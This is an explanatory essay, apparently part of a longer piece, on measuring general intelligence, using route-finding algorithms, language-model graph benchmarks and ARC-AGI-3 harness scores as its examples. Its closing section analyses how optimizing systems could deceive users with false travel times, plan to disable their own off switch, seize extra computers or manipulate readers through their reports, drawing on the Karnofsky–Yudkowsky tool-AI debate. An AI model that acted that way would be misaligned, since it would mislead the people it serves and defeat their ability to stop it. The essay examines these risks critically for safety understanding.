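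The next quantity, M, is the area under the curve of h × ψ(h), so successes on harder puzzles count for more. M is 4 for the specialist and 2 for the generalist. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define spread as S = √(2M − Ψ²) and generality as 1/S. The specialist has a spread of √(8 − 4) = 2 and a generality of 0.5. The generalist has a spread of √(4 − 4) = 0, so its generality is infinite.

The measure also has a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1. A perfect generalist scores 1, and an agent that does equally well at every level of difficulty, such as the number specialist, scores 0.

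They applied the measure to people, animals and machines. One test was a kind of route-finding, in which 496 people attempted 23 mazes, trying to collect as many yellow dots as possible. The average normalised generality was 0.31, and about 13 per cent of participants scored below 0, which means that they tended to fail on the easier mazes. Participants' capability was almost uncorrelated with their generality (0.03).

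In a second test, 48 people and 12 programs completed series of letters. Two programs designed to detect arithmetic patterns solved some difficult series but failed easy ones that followed other patterns. They were very capable but less general than most of the people. On another set of tasks, however, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general.

A route-finder could get a perfect score on the maze test. If the player can only move forwards, every route passes the same number of junctions. A programmer could therefore give junctions with a dot a weight of 0 and the others a weight of 1, and Dijkstra's algorithm would solve every maze. Its generality would be infinite because it would never fail at any level of difficulty.

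This absurd result comes from applying the measure to a single type of task. The measure describes how evenly an agent covers the tasks in a test, so the result is informative about general intelligence only if the test is broad. The result also depends on how difficulty is measured. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify irises by the size of their petals and sepals, changing the measure of difficulty changed which program was the most general.

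### Two scales for artificial general intelligence

Two proposals try to grade machines directly. One is *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the source of the grid of performance and generality in the first section. It defines a general system as one that can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and adds that such a system should recognise when to ask a person for help. A route-finder cannot do a wide range of tasks or recognise when it needs help.

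The route-finder's performance level on the grid is less clear. Morris and colleagues place Stockfish at Level 5, "superhuman", but put calculator software at Level 0, "no AI", although a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. A route-finder searches, like Stockfish, and follows a fixed, fully understood procedure, like a calculator. Morris and colleagues say that definitions should depend on what a system can do, not how it does it, yet their lowest level seems to depend on what people are willing to call AI.

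An ordinary person is also hard to rate, because the result depends on which tasks are listed. The percentiles compare a system with adults who already have the relevant skill, so its English essays are compared with those of adults who are fluent and literate in English. Someone with an ordinary education would probably be "competent" on a list of everyday tasks but would fall well short on a list of professional ones, since hardly anyone can do most jobs as well as the average person who does them for a living.

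Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list and what proportion a system must pass. They expect the pass mark to be very high but below 100 per cent, because individual people are inconsistent too. Testers would keep adding tasks to the list, and could show that a system was not general by finding tasks that people can typically do but it cannot. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up, proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities that a general system should match.

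*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the grid for treating generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general". Their own scale is graded, and its fourth level requires success in the majority of human cognitive domains. Applying that level still requires deciding how many domains there are.

The other proposal, *A Definition of AGI*, fixes the list in advance. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from decades of test results:

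- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI. A route-finder could earn at most two points, one for planning and one for spatial scanning. The sample question for planning is to arrange a 14-day trip to three cities with direct flights between only some of them, and spatial scanning includes finding a path through a maze. A route-finder cannot read either question, so it would score 0 unless a person turned the questions into graphs for it.

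A score of 100 represents a well-educated adult, so many people would score lower. Someone who never studied calculus would lose two points. A blind adult would lose most of the ten points for visual processing, although few people would consider her intelligence less general. The scale therefore measures both breadth of ability and resemblance to a particular kind of person.

The paper that proposed the definition gave GPT-4 (2023) a score of 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 (2025) a score of 57. Both got 0 for storing long-term memories. The definition deliberately weights its ten abilities equally to favour breadth, but different weights would change the scores. If long-term memory storage counted for half of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall to about 32. If that ability were left out, the score would rise to about 63.

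The kind of average matters too. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes a root. On five areas of general knowledge, GPT-4 scored 100, 100, 100, 100 and 0. The ordinary average is 80, but the geometric mean is given as 6.3. (A strict geometric mean would be 0, so the calculation must have used a very small number in place of the zero.)

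A geometric mean would rank the generalist above the specialist in the four-task example. Even if the drive had a weight of 0.9 and the other tasks shared the rest, the specialist would score 0 and the generalist 0.6. But a person who could do 99 tasks perfectly and the hundredth not at all would also score 0, which seems much too harsh.

### Whether people are general

Some researchers doubt that even people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. He complained that the term refers to human-level intelligence, which he thinks only appears general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder says Hassabis accused LeCun of a category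 error. The error is probably treating "general" as if it meant "universal".

A counting argument supports LeCun. A grid of 20 squares, each black or white, can show 2^20 pictures, or about a million. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to sort those pictures into two piles. People can easily learn to sort them by whether black squares outnumber white ones, or whether the picture is symmetrical. But nearly all of the ways follow no pattern, so a person could learn one only by memorising around a million answers. Human abilities may seem general to us partly because the tasks we think of are the ones we can grasp.

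The counterargument is that people's inability to learn patternless rules hardly matters, because the world has patterns. This is also the reply to the no-free-lunch theorem. People can also deal with things they did not evolve to handle, such as group theory and Rubik's Cube. With enough paper and time, a person can carry out any procedure that a computer can, though the time needed may be very long. At one junction a minute, working through Dijkstra's algorithm for an average journey in Western Europe would take nearly 18 years without sleep.

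The two positions are closer than they sound, because people can do only a tiny fraction of all conceivable tasks but a very large share of the tasks that anyone cares about. LeCun's complaint is strongest against people who use "general" to mean "human-level" and forget that they have chosen human ability as the standard.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to that standard, and ask why apes should not serve instead, since apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. They mainly argue against the idea that we can rank all minds on a single line, from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. They think intelligence has a huge number of dimensions, one for each combination of goal and environment, and that there is no correct way to add them up. They draw on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have a set of more specific abilities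 instead of one all-purpose capacity.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier might identify thousands of objects correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. If intelligence were a single scale, this error would show that the classifier was far less intelligent than people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it shows only that the classifier has a blind spot, as people do when an optical illusion fools them. They are equally sceptical of high scores on IQ tests. Such scores may go with other abilities in people, but there is no reason to assume that they do in a machine.

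Their argument is persuasive against precise scores, but it does not make every comparison arbitrary. They accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. In the four-task example, the specialist comes out ahead on an ordinary weighted average only if a single task has more than 60 per cent of the weight, and the same is true of a test with a hundred tasks. Nobody trying to measure breadth would choose such weights, so it is safe to call a person more general than a route-finder.

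Comparisons between a person and a language model are much less reliable. Each does many things better than the other, so a modest change in how much each task counts could reverse the result.

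## Language models that plan routes and do much else

A large language model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude can plan a journey, mark an essay and find the fault in a computer program. It is a general-purpose model, meaning a trained model that people can use for many different tasks. Yet its training starts with a single narrow task, predicting the next word of a text.

### How predicting words can produce broad ability

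The model reads the beginning of a text and gives every possible next word a probability. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are often only parts of words.) The training program compares this prediction with the actual next word. If the model gave that word a probability of p, the penalty is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/16 costs 4. For a text of T words, the average penalty is

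L = −(1/T) Σ log₂ p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)),

where x_t is the word in position t and the sum runs over all positions. The training program makes many small changes to the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in whatever direction lowers L.

The formula contains nothing about arithmetic, cooking or chess, but the texts cover all three. To complete "seventeen plus twenty-six is", a model must either have memorised the sum or be able to add. Memorising soon stops working, because there are about 8 × 10^19 ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers and hardly any of their sums appear in print. A procedure for addition would lower the penalty on all of them and take up much less of the model than memorised answers. Similarly, knowing the rules of chess helps a model predict the moves in a game, and being able to find the quickest route helps it predict the answer to a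 textbook exercise about road times. Training a model to predict varied text therefore rewards many different skills, so a system with a narrow objective can still have broad abilities.

But the reward for a rare skill is small. Suppose a skill matters for one word in a million and raises that word's probability from 1/1,000 to nearly 1. The penalty on that word falls by 10 bits, but the average penalty per word falls by only a hundred-thousandth of a bit. This may be one reason why language models are so uneven.

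Companies also train the models further, on examples of good answers and by rewarding correct solutions, so predicting text does not explain everything current models can do. In March 2026, models trained only to predict text still did poorly on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when they answered without reasoning first. Models that reason at length before answering now score up to 98.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, the score list of the foundation that runs the test.

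### A model that learned the routes but not the map

With less varied data, the same training task produces a very narrow system. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) used the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, but trained it on routes through Manhattan instead of prose. They generated these routes as sequences of turns between the start and end points of real taxi rides. The resulting models could only produce routes, although some had 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the largest version of GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs on most subjects.

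The language models found valid routes between junctions in Manhattan, usually the shortest ones. But when Keyon Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the models' answers, it looked little like Manhattan. Vafa told MIT News in 2024 that closing 1 per cent of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent. A route-finding algorithm would stay as accurate as before once someone had deleted the closed streets from its graph.

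A model can give good directions without a coherent map because ordinary trips do not test the whole map. On a real map, routes that end at the same junction can continue in the same ways, but routes that end at different junctions usually cannot. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reuses the Manhattan data with models trained to predict several steps ahead instead of one. One of its measures takes two routes to different junctions and a turn that is legal after only one of them. A model passes if it gives that turn a probability above 0.01 after the route where it is legal and below 0.01 after the other.

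These models are small and were trained only on Manhattan, so their failures are weak evidence of what a large model learns about cities from text. *TransitLM* (2026) tested six general-purpose models on 1,000 public transport journeys in four cities, without giving them a map. Gemini-3.1-Pro did best, but only 75.5 per cent of its routes were connected, meaning that they had no jumps a passenger couldn't make, and only 40.2 per cent exactly matched the reference route.

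*TransitLM* attributes the models' poor results to a lack of local knowledge rather than to their size. This seems right, since most people would also do worse in a city they had only read about. The paper also reports that one model trained on three kinds of journey planning together did no worse on any measure than models trained on each separately. All three kinds depend on the same network of stops, so knowledge gained from one was useful for the others.

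### Three ways to answer a route question

A model that is given a map doesn't have to recall one. Suppose someone types the five towns and seven roads from the earlier example into a chatbot and asks for the quickest way from A to E. The quickest route is A–C–B–D–E, although A–C–E looks more direct.

If the model answers directly, it has to choose the first town after a single pass through its layers, a fixed number of processing stages. This may work for five towns. On a larger map, the search needs more successive steps than the model has layers, so the model has to rely on memory or on what looks plausible.

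It can also reason step by step, writing out the tentative distances as it goes. The written text serves as memory, and the model can take as many steps as it needs. But it can misread a number or skip a road at any step. If a model made an uncorrected error on one step in 200, it would complete 120 steps without a mistake only 55 per cent of the time. With one error per million steps, the chance of correctly completing the 9.3 million steps of an average search on the map of Western Europe would be about one in 11,000. Models can notice and correct some mistakes, so the true figures would be better, but not by enough to make the method sensible for real maps.

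The third way is for the model to write a shortest-path program of perhaps twenty lines, run it on the map and report the result. Once the program correctly implements Dijkstra's algorithm, its accuracy no longer depends on the model, and the proof that the algorithm finds the best route applies to it.

### What happens on larger graphs

*Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) tested models that reason step by step. Most got fewer than half of the problems right once the graph had more than 120 nodes. A town laid out as a grid of ten blocks by ten has 121 junctions. At the speed measured on the European map, Dijkstra's algorithm would process a map of that size in about 30 microseconds.

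Larger graphs are harder to solve, but they also take more words to describe. To separate the two effects, the same researchers kept some graphs unchanged and lengthened only the descriptions. Accuracy fell again, so the models do worse with longer descriptions even when the problem is no harder.

The way a graph is written down also affects how well a language model solves problems about it. The road from A to B can appear as a sentence ("a road of 4 minutes joins A and B"), as an entry in a list of each town's neighbours, or as a number in a table with a row and a column for every town. A shortest-path program returns a route of the same length from any of these. *GTA* (2026) tested eight language models on 24 classical graph problems, with more than 100,000 examples in four formats, and found that accuracy depended strongly on the format. The best format varied with the model and with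 the size, density and shape of the graph. The format affected even the strongest reasoning models, though less.

*GTA* also tried to exploit this by adding a component that learns which format suits a problem, along with instructions to plan and to split the problem into parts. It left the language model unchanged. The score of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, rose from 53.5 to 69.1 per cent on the easier problems and from 33.0 to 41.5 per cent on the harder ones. These are substantial gains from rewriting the question, but Phi-4 still got most of the harder problems wrong.

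Writing a program helps much more. *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning*, a 2025 paper from Renmin University of China, argues that earlier tests underestimated language models, even GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, by making them imitate an algorithm in words instead of designing one. The researchers report nearly perfect accuracy on those tests when they told models to design an algorithm first and then write the code. On 239 harder problems they collected from four competition platforms, the method beat GPT-4o-mini on its own and all earlier methods by a wide margin, but they do not claim near-perfect accuracy there.

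A language model that writes out Dijkstra's algorithm for the standard problem may well be only reciting a textbook. Choosing the right algorithm for a situation is harder. In the earlier example of the electric car, a model that recited Dijkstra's algorithm would return the wrong route. To find the right one, it would have to take the downhill road into account and use the Bellman–Ford method instead.

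The program also needs the map. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares reasoning in words with writing code on graphs of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 nodes. It distinguishes between programs that load the graph from a file and programs that receive it inline. Loading a file is no harder with 10,000 nodes than with ten, but a model can make mistakes when it copies 10,000 nodes from a message into a program.

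### Reading maps and instructions

In daily life, requests for routes are often vague, and the map is often a picture. *MapTab* (2026) gives models 328 images of real maps, covering the metro networks of 160 cities and 168 tourist attractions, along with tables of details missing from the images. To plan a route, a model has to see which lines meet at which stations, match the names to the table and weigh several criteria at once.

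*Map2Route* (2026) tests the other half of the job, turning instructions into a route. It provides ready-made maps that label the objects in a scene. The instructions can refer to one object by way of another, require several stops in a fixed order, and state a preference that applies to only part of the journey. An instruction might be "Go to the table next to the window, then to the kitchen, and keep off the rug on the way there if you can". The researchers adapted seven existing planning methods for the test, and all seven did worse as the instructions and routes became more complicated. The researchers' own method did better, but still far worse than people. Two experts annotated all 40 scenes, so the instructions may reflect their habits.

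Specialised programs have kept their advantage over language models in route-finding. Contraction hierarchies find the length of the best route in less time than a language model takes to produce a single word. They are also provably guaranteed to find the best route in their graph, and there is no such guarantee for a language model. A language model's advantage is that it can work out what the person wants, choose the program, write it if necessary and apply it. If someone asks how to reach a wedding by two o'clock with a grandmother who cannot climb stairs, a language model can give stations without lifts a large penalty and run the algorithm to find a route.

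This combination is only as reliable as the model's part of it. If the model enters distances when the traveller wanted times, the program will return the provably shortest route, which may take an hour longer than the fastest one.

### A test with no instructions

Questions about routes are one family of tasks, however they are phrased. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is meant to measure something broader. It applies Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning to small turn-based games that the player has never seen. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues write that a model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of legal actions. It is not told the rules, the objects or the goal, and has to work them out by playing.

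The score compares the number of actions a model uses with the number people needed. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model scores 100 per cent if it completes every level in no more actions than the median for that level.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states that people can solve all of the games. However, OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent, because many testers used more actions than the median or did not finish.

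At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, with 0.50 per cent, as Buntz (2026) recalls in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. ARC Prize revised the launch scores in April. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 per cent in September.

### Why Astra has two scores

Headlines often gave Astra's score as 99.9 per cent instead. Both figures are genuine, and ARC Prize published them together. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes the model's moves back.

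Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Under the Provider Adapter harness, the system also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses a long history instead of losing it. A model under the Standard harness is like a person playing chess by post who forgets all their reasoning after each move and has only some notes to go by.

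OpenAI had complained about this before Astra appeared. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied that it avoids settings specific to one company to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

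The 99.9 per cent is therefore not comparable with other models' scores under the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The proper comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 per cent, which is still a large improvement in about two months.

The higher score is a fair measure of how well Astra plays with the kind of memory it has in OpenAI's own products. Under the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting. Astra apparently did worse under the Standard harness mostly because it lacked a record of its own thinking, rather than the ability to work out the games.

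ARC Prize also lists newer models: GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. It does not name the harness, but these are probably adapter scores, since the same list gives 99.95 per cent for GPT-6. The only Standard scores reported for these newer models are the following figures from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), published on a small news site. If these figures are right, the like-for-like record has risen from 62.7 to 81.2 per cent.

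| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7%, probably with the adapter |

### Models that write their own route-finders

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, that let it write and run code. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find a route through the maze, which meant working out what the nodes and links were and building the graph. It then wrote programs for the fights and the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Human testers had no such tools, so these results reflect the model and its tools together.

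Zeng and colleagues built a harness that requires this approach. The model must write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything it has seen so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games under the official harness and 95.35 per cent with the new harness, with no change to its parameters. A combination of two Claude models reached about 99 per cent. These figures are self-reported and slightly overstate the method's performance, because whenever a game scored below 80, the researchers ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a similar system, Tycho, at 100 per cent on the same public games, also without official verification.

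The taxi models of 2024 produced good routes, but their internal street map made no sense, and nobody could correct it because it was not written down. By contrast, a model that writes the rules of a game as a program has an explicit world model, which it can test and repair. This does not prove that the network's internal representation of the game is any more coherent.

ARC-AGI-3 is still a limited test of breadth. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. Even so, Astra with the adapter needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency.

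Physical tasks show the unevenness better. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a test from November 2026 in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot by writing code, while a separate program kept it balanced. All nine got full marks for navigating a warehouse, but the robots could rarely grip anything. No model put any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

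Specialised systems do not always keep their lead, however. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on another simulated robot test, better than most AI systems built to control robots, although nobody had explicitly trained it for some of the tasks. No known method for folding a shirt is provably the best, so a system specialised for that task is not guaranteed to do best.

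### The first-step fallacy

People have often treated success on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, following the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, called this the first-step fallacy. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he argued that limited early success gives no reason to expect eventual success. His brother Stuart compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon.

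This mistake is the first of four that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She notes that people hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, and later IBM's quiz program Watson and the language model GPT-3, as first steps.

Shortest-path algorithms support the criticism. Hub labels are far faster than Dijkstra's algorithm, but they are no closer to solving a crossword. If speeding up route-finding led towards general intelligence, some sign of it should have appeared by now.

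In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3 models of several sizes by the same method. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit additions right about half the time, and the largest, with 175 billion, got them all right, though nobody had added a program for arithmetic. Other abilities also improved with size. Later models went much further, with GPT-5 scoring about twice as high as GPT-4 on the ten-ability scale described earlier. The models gained their range of abilities gradually, largely because developers gave one method more data and computing power.

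A programmer has to replace Dijkstra's algorithm or rebuild its graph to get from routes to round trips, whereas a user of GPT-3 only had to type different examples to get from addition to translation. This difference is important because each task a method does without having been designed for it is some evidence that it will manage the next, while a success engineered for one task is hardly any evidence. Dreyfus and Mitchell were right that the inference fails in general, but it is much stronger for language models than for chess programs.

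Their defenders can reply that scaling was not enough, because more text and parameters did not solve ARC-AGI-1 and researchers had to get models to reason before answering. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose steeply again when models could keep that reasoning from one move to the next. Both were new ideas that nobody could have counted on in advance. The other side can answer that these ideas were also general. Reasoning at length improved models' performance in mathematics and programming as well as on coloured-grid puzzles, whereas contraction hierarchies improved only route-finding.

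Neither reply settles how far the method will go, and a high score on one test is weak evidence of breadth. For example, Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, though such a small model can presumably do little else.

A narrow success can also contribute to a general system without being an early version of one. Astra's maze program, for example, could draw on route-finding methods that people had developed since the 1950s.

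## Whether a general system could be as harmless as a route-finder

A satnav may send a driver down a farm track, but nobody suspects it of doing so on purpose. Engineers did not have to train it to be honest, either. Three facts about the search prevent it from deceiving its users or resisting their attempts to stop it:

- The program's options are paths on the map.
- A path's score depends only on the costs of its links.
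- Nothing on the map stands for the driver, the program or its off switch.

On the five-town map, the route A–C–B–D–E takes 11 minutes. Its score would still be 11 if the driver believed the trip would take an hour, ignored the directions or closed the app halfway, so misleading the driver or keeping the app open cannot improve a path's score. A faster computer or a larger map would not change this, but neither would fix a cost function that measures the wrong thing.

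### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose a company judges its navigation app by how often drivers follow the directions, and adds to the route search a learning program that chooses which journey time to display. If 60 per cent of drivers follow a route when the screen shows the true time of 11 minutes, and 80 per cent follow it when the screen shows 9, the program will end up showing 9. Nobody programmed it to deceive drivers, but it can display false times and its score depends on what drivers do. The app is as narrow as before, so narrowness alone does not prevent deception.

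Travel times can also depend on the routes drivers take. If ten thousand people get the same recommendation, the road fills up, and the next search uses the slower speeds. Each search still treats travel times as fixed, so the program never picks a route for its effect on traffic. A city could change that by scoring all the day's recommendations together to minimise total travel time. Some drivers would then get detours. If drivers refused detours they knew about, and the program could choose what to tell them, it would score better by calling a detour the quickest route than by telling the truth.

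Most road maps include the building that houses the company's computers, so in a sense the program is on the map. This makes no difference, because road lengths don't change when the building loses power. But a graph can represent much more than roads, as the jug puzzle showed, and an engineer could represent an off switch in one.

Suppose a delivery robot travels from A to E on the five-town map, and a guard at D switches off any robot that arrives with a working off switch. The engineer gives each town two nodes, one for a robot with a working switch and one for a robot with a disabled switch. Disabling the switch at A takes half a minute, so the engineer adds a half-minute link between the two nodes there. A robot with a working switch has to avoid D, so its best route is A–C–E, which takes 12 minutes. A robot that disables its switch can take the usual route through D, which takes 0.5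 + 11 = 11.5 minutes in total. Dijkstra's algorithm therefore returns a plan that begins by disabling the switch. If disabling it took two minutes, the algorithm would return A–C–E instead.

This is the same algorithm that finds routes on a phone. Only the graph is different, and an engineer had to add the switch to it. A system that builds its own model of the world might include the switch without anyone intending it.

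### Karnofsky's argument from Google Maps

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2012 that even a very general system could stay as harmless as a map program. Another writer reposted his essay as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was trying to work out how to give future AI goals compatible with human values. Karnofsky objected that the institute assumed such AI would have goals at all.

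As he understood Google Maps, it scores several routes and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program as a whole does not maximise anything, so nothing would lead it to trick the user. He thought nearly all software worked this way or easily could. IBM's Watson gave its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its best answers with a score for each.

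In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both calculate which action would score best, and only the last step differs. If programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can have the program report the action's likely effects and some alternatives instead of acting. He suspected, but was not very confident, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking any, which would make this separation possible in general AI too.

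He had sketched such a program a year earlier in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, published the exchange. Slightly simplified, the "Google Maps AGI" looks like this:

```
goal = work_out_what_user_wants(request)
best = none
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if outcome suits goal better than best so far:
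        best = action
report(best)
```

The program works from a fixed set of data and does not collect more. Karnofsky thought only the prediction step needed abilities beyond those of people and existing computers. Replacing the program's last line with an instruction to carry out the action would turn the tool into an agent.

In the 2012 essay, Karnofsky also answers three objections. The first was that general AI would come from a program that rewrites its own code, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He replied that programmers could stop the rewriting after a set number of rounds and keep the result as a tool. The second was that a tool would have to act to gather data. He replied that it could identify which data would help, and people could collect them. The third was that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He thought that anyone so reckless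 would also ignore research on safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

In the emails, Karnofsky agreed with Tallinn that his tool would be enormously dangerous, because a greedy or malicious user could ask it how to gain control of the world. Tallinn also worried that someone could easily turn it into an agent. A short "master" program could repeatedly query the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and send that data each time.

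Tallinn suspected that the proposal was appealing because of the comparison with maps. He thought the tool was either a narrow system, safe only because it was well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people, or it only seemed safe because he and Karnofsky were imagining it working on a narrow problem. Karnofsky did not accept that it had to be narrow.

Tallinn also asked what the tool would do with an extremely hard question. A system able to plan its own calculations might find that it needed more computers, and take them. Dijkstra's algorithm cannot do this. If the graph is too large, the program runs out of memory and stops.

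### Four unexplained parts

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky objected that Karnofsky's sketch named the difficult parts without saying how they would work. He called four of these parts "magical", his term for components nobody has yet explained. In a route-finder, people either supply each of the four themselves or fully understand how it works.

| Part | Route-finder | "Google Maps AGI" |
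|---|---|---|
| Grasping what the user wants | The user enters a destination and ticks a few boxes | The program has to work it out from a request in ordinary language |
| World model | A graph with a cost on every link | Predictions of what any action would lead to, including how people would react |
| Planner | An exact search with a proof | A search that cannot check every action and has to settle for a good one |
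| Explanation | A line on a map and a journey time | An account of a plan that may be too complicated for anyone to follow |

Yudkowsky illustrated the planner's difficulty with Rubik's Cube, but he also drew a conclusion about faster search methods on maps. Many of these methods don't guarantee the best route, and the route they find depends partly on the method. Weighted A*, for example, multiplies A*'s estimate of the remaining distance by a number greater than 1, which steers the search more directly towards the destination. If A*'s estimates are never too high and the weight is 1.5, the route it finds takes at most 1.5 times as long as the best one.

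Suppose the program correctly estimates the remaining times to E on the five-town map as 9 minutes from C, 8 from B and 3 from D. With a weight of 1.5, C ranks at 2 + 1.5 × 9 = 15.5 and B at 4 + 1.5 × 8 = 16, so the program settles C. E then ranks first, at 12, and the program returns A–C–E. With a weight of 3, B ranks ahead of C, and the program returns A–B–D–E. Both routes take 12 minutes, one more than necessary. Someone who knew the map, the destination and the travel times, but not the weight, could not tell which route the program would return.

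A minute hardly matters to a driver. But Yudkowsky expected a general system's plans to depend in the same way on which ideas its search could reach easily, so knowing the system's goal would not be enough to predict its plans.

A route is easy to explain, because a driver can see the roads and add up the times. Anyone with the list of final distances can also check that no shorter route exists. On the five-town map, these distances are, in minutes, 0 for A, 2 for C, 3 for B, 8 for D and 11 for E. No road takes less time than the difference between the figures at its two ends. C–E, for instance, takes 10 minutes, and the difference is 9. The figure is 0 at A and 11 at E, so every route between them takes at least 11 minutes. Anyone can do this check on all seven roads without trusting the program.

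Yudkowsky contrasted this kind of output with Deep Blue's. If Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Similarly, a planning program might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and biologists might be unable to work out for themselves whether the protein would fold as predicted. They could still test the protein in a laboratory, so some plans can be checked even when people cannot follow the reasoning, but a plan for running a country would be much harder to test.

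### When a report becomes an action

An obvious remedy, requiring plans that people can understand, means the program has to predict what people will understand. Its world model must therefore include them, and its choice of what to report can then become a way of influencing them.

A program can produce a report in two ways. It can find the best action and print it in a fixed format, as a route-finder draws a line on a map. Or it can compare possible reports. For each report r, it predicts what the reader would do, a(r), and how good the outcome would be, U(a(r)), then prints the report with the highest U. This second kind of program controls only a screen, but it chooses its words for their effect on the reader, as an agent chooses its actions. The app that shows 9 minutes instead of 11 is a crude example of this second kind.

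Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur, in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program replies that he is certain to die soon, and he despairs and takes his own life. His death makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

The program in this example is flawed because it scores reports by their accuracy, and a report can affect whether it turns out to be accurate. Scoring reports by the outcome instead would allow false ones, if a falsehood led the reader to do what the program scored highest. Scoring them by the reader's happiness would favour reports that persuaded him to take drugs. Yudkowsky wanted to show that someone still has to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into a program. He did not claim that any one of these failures was certain.

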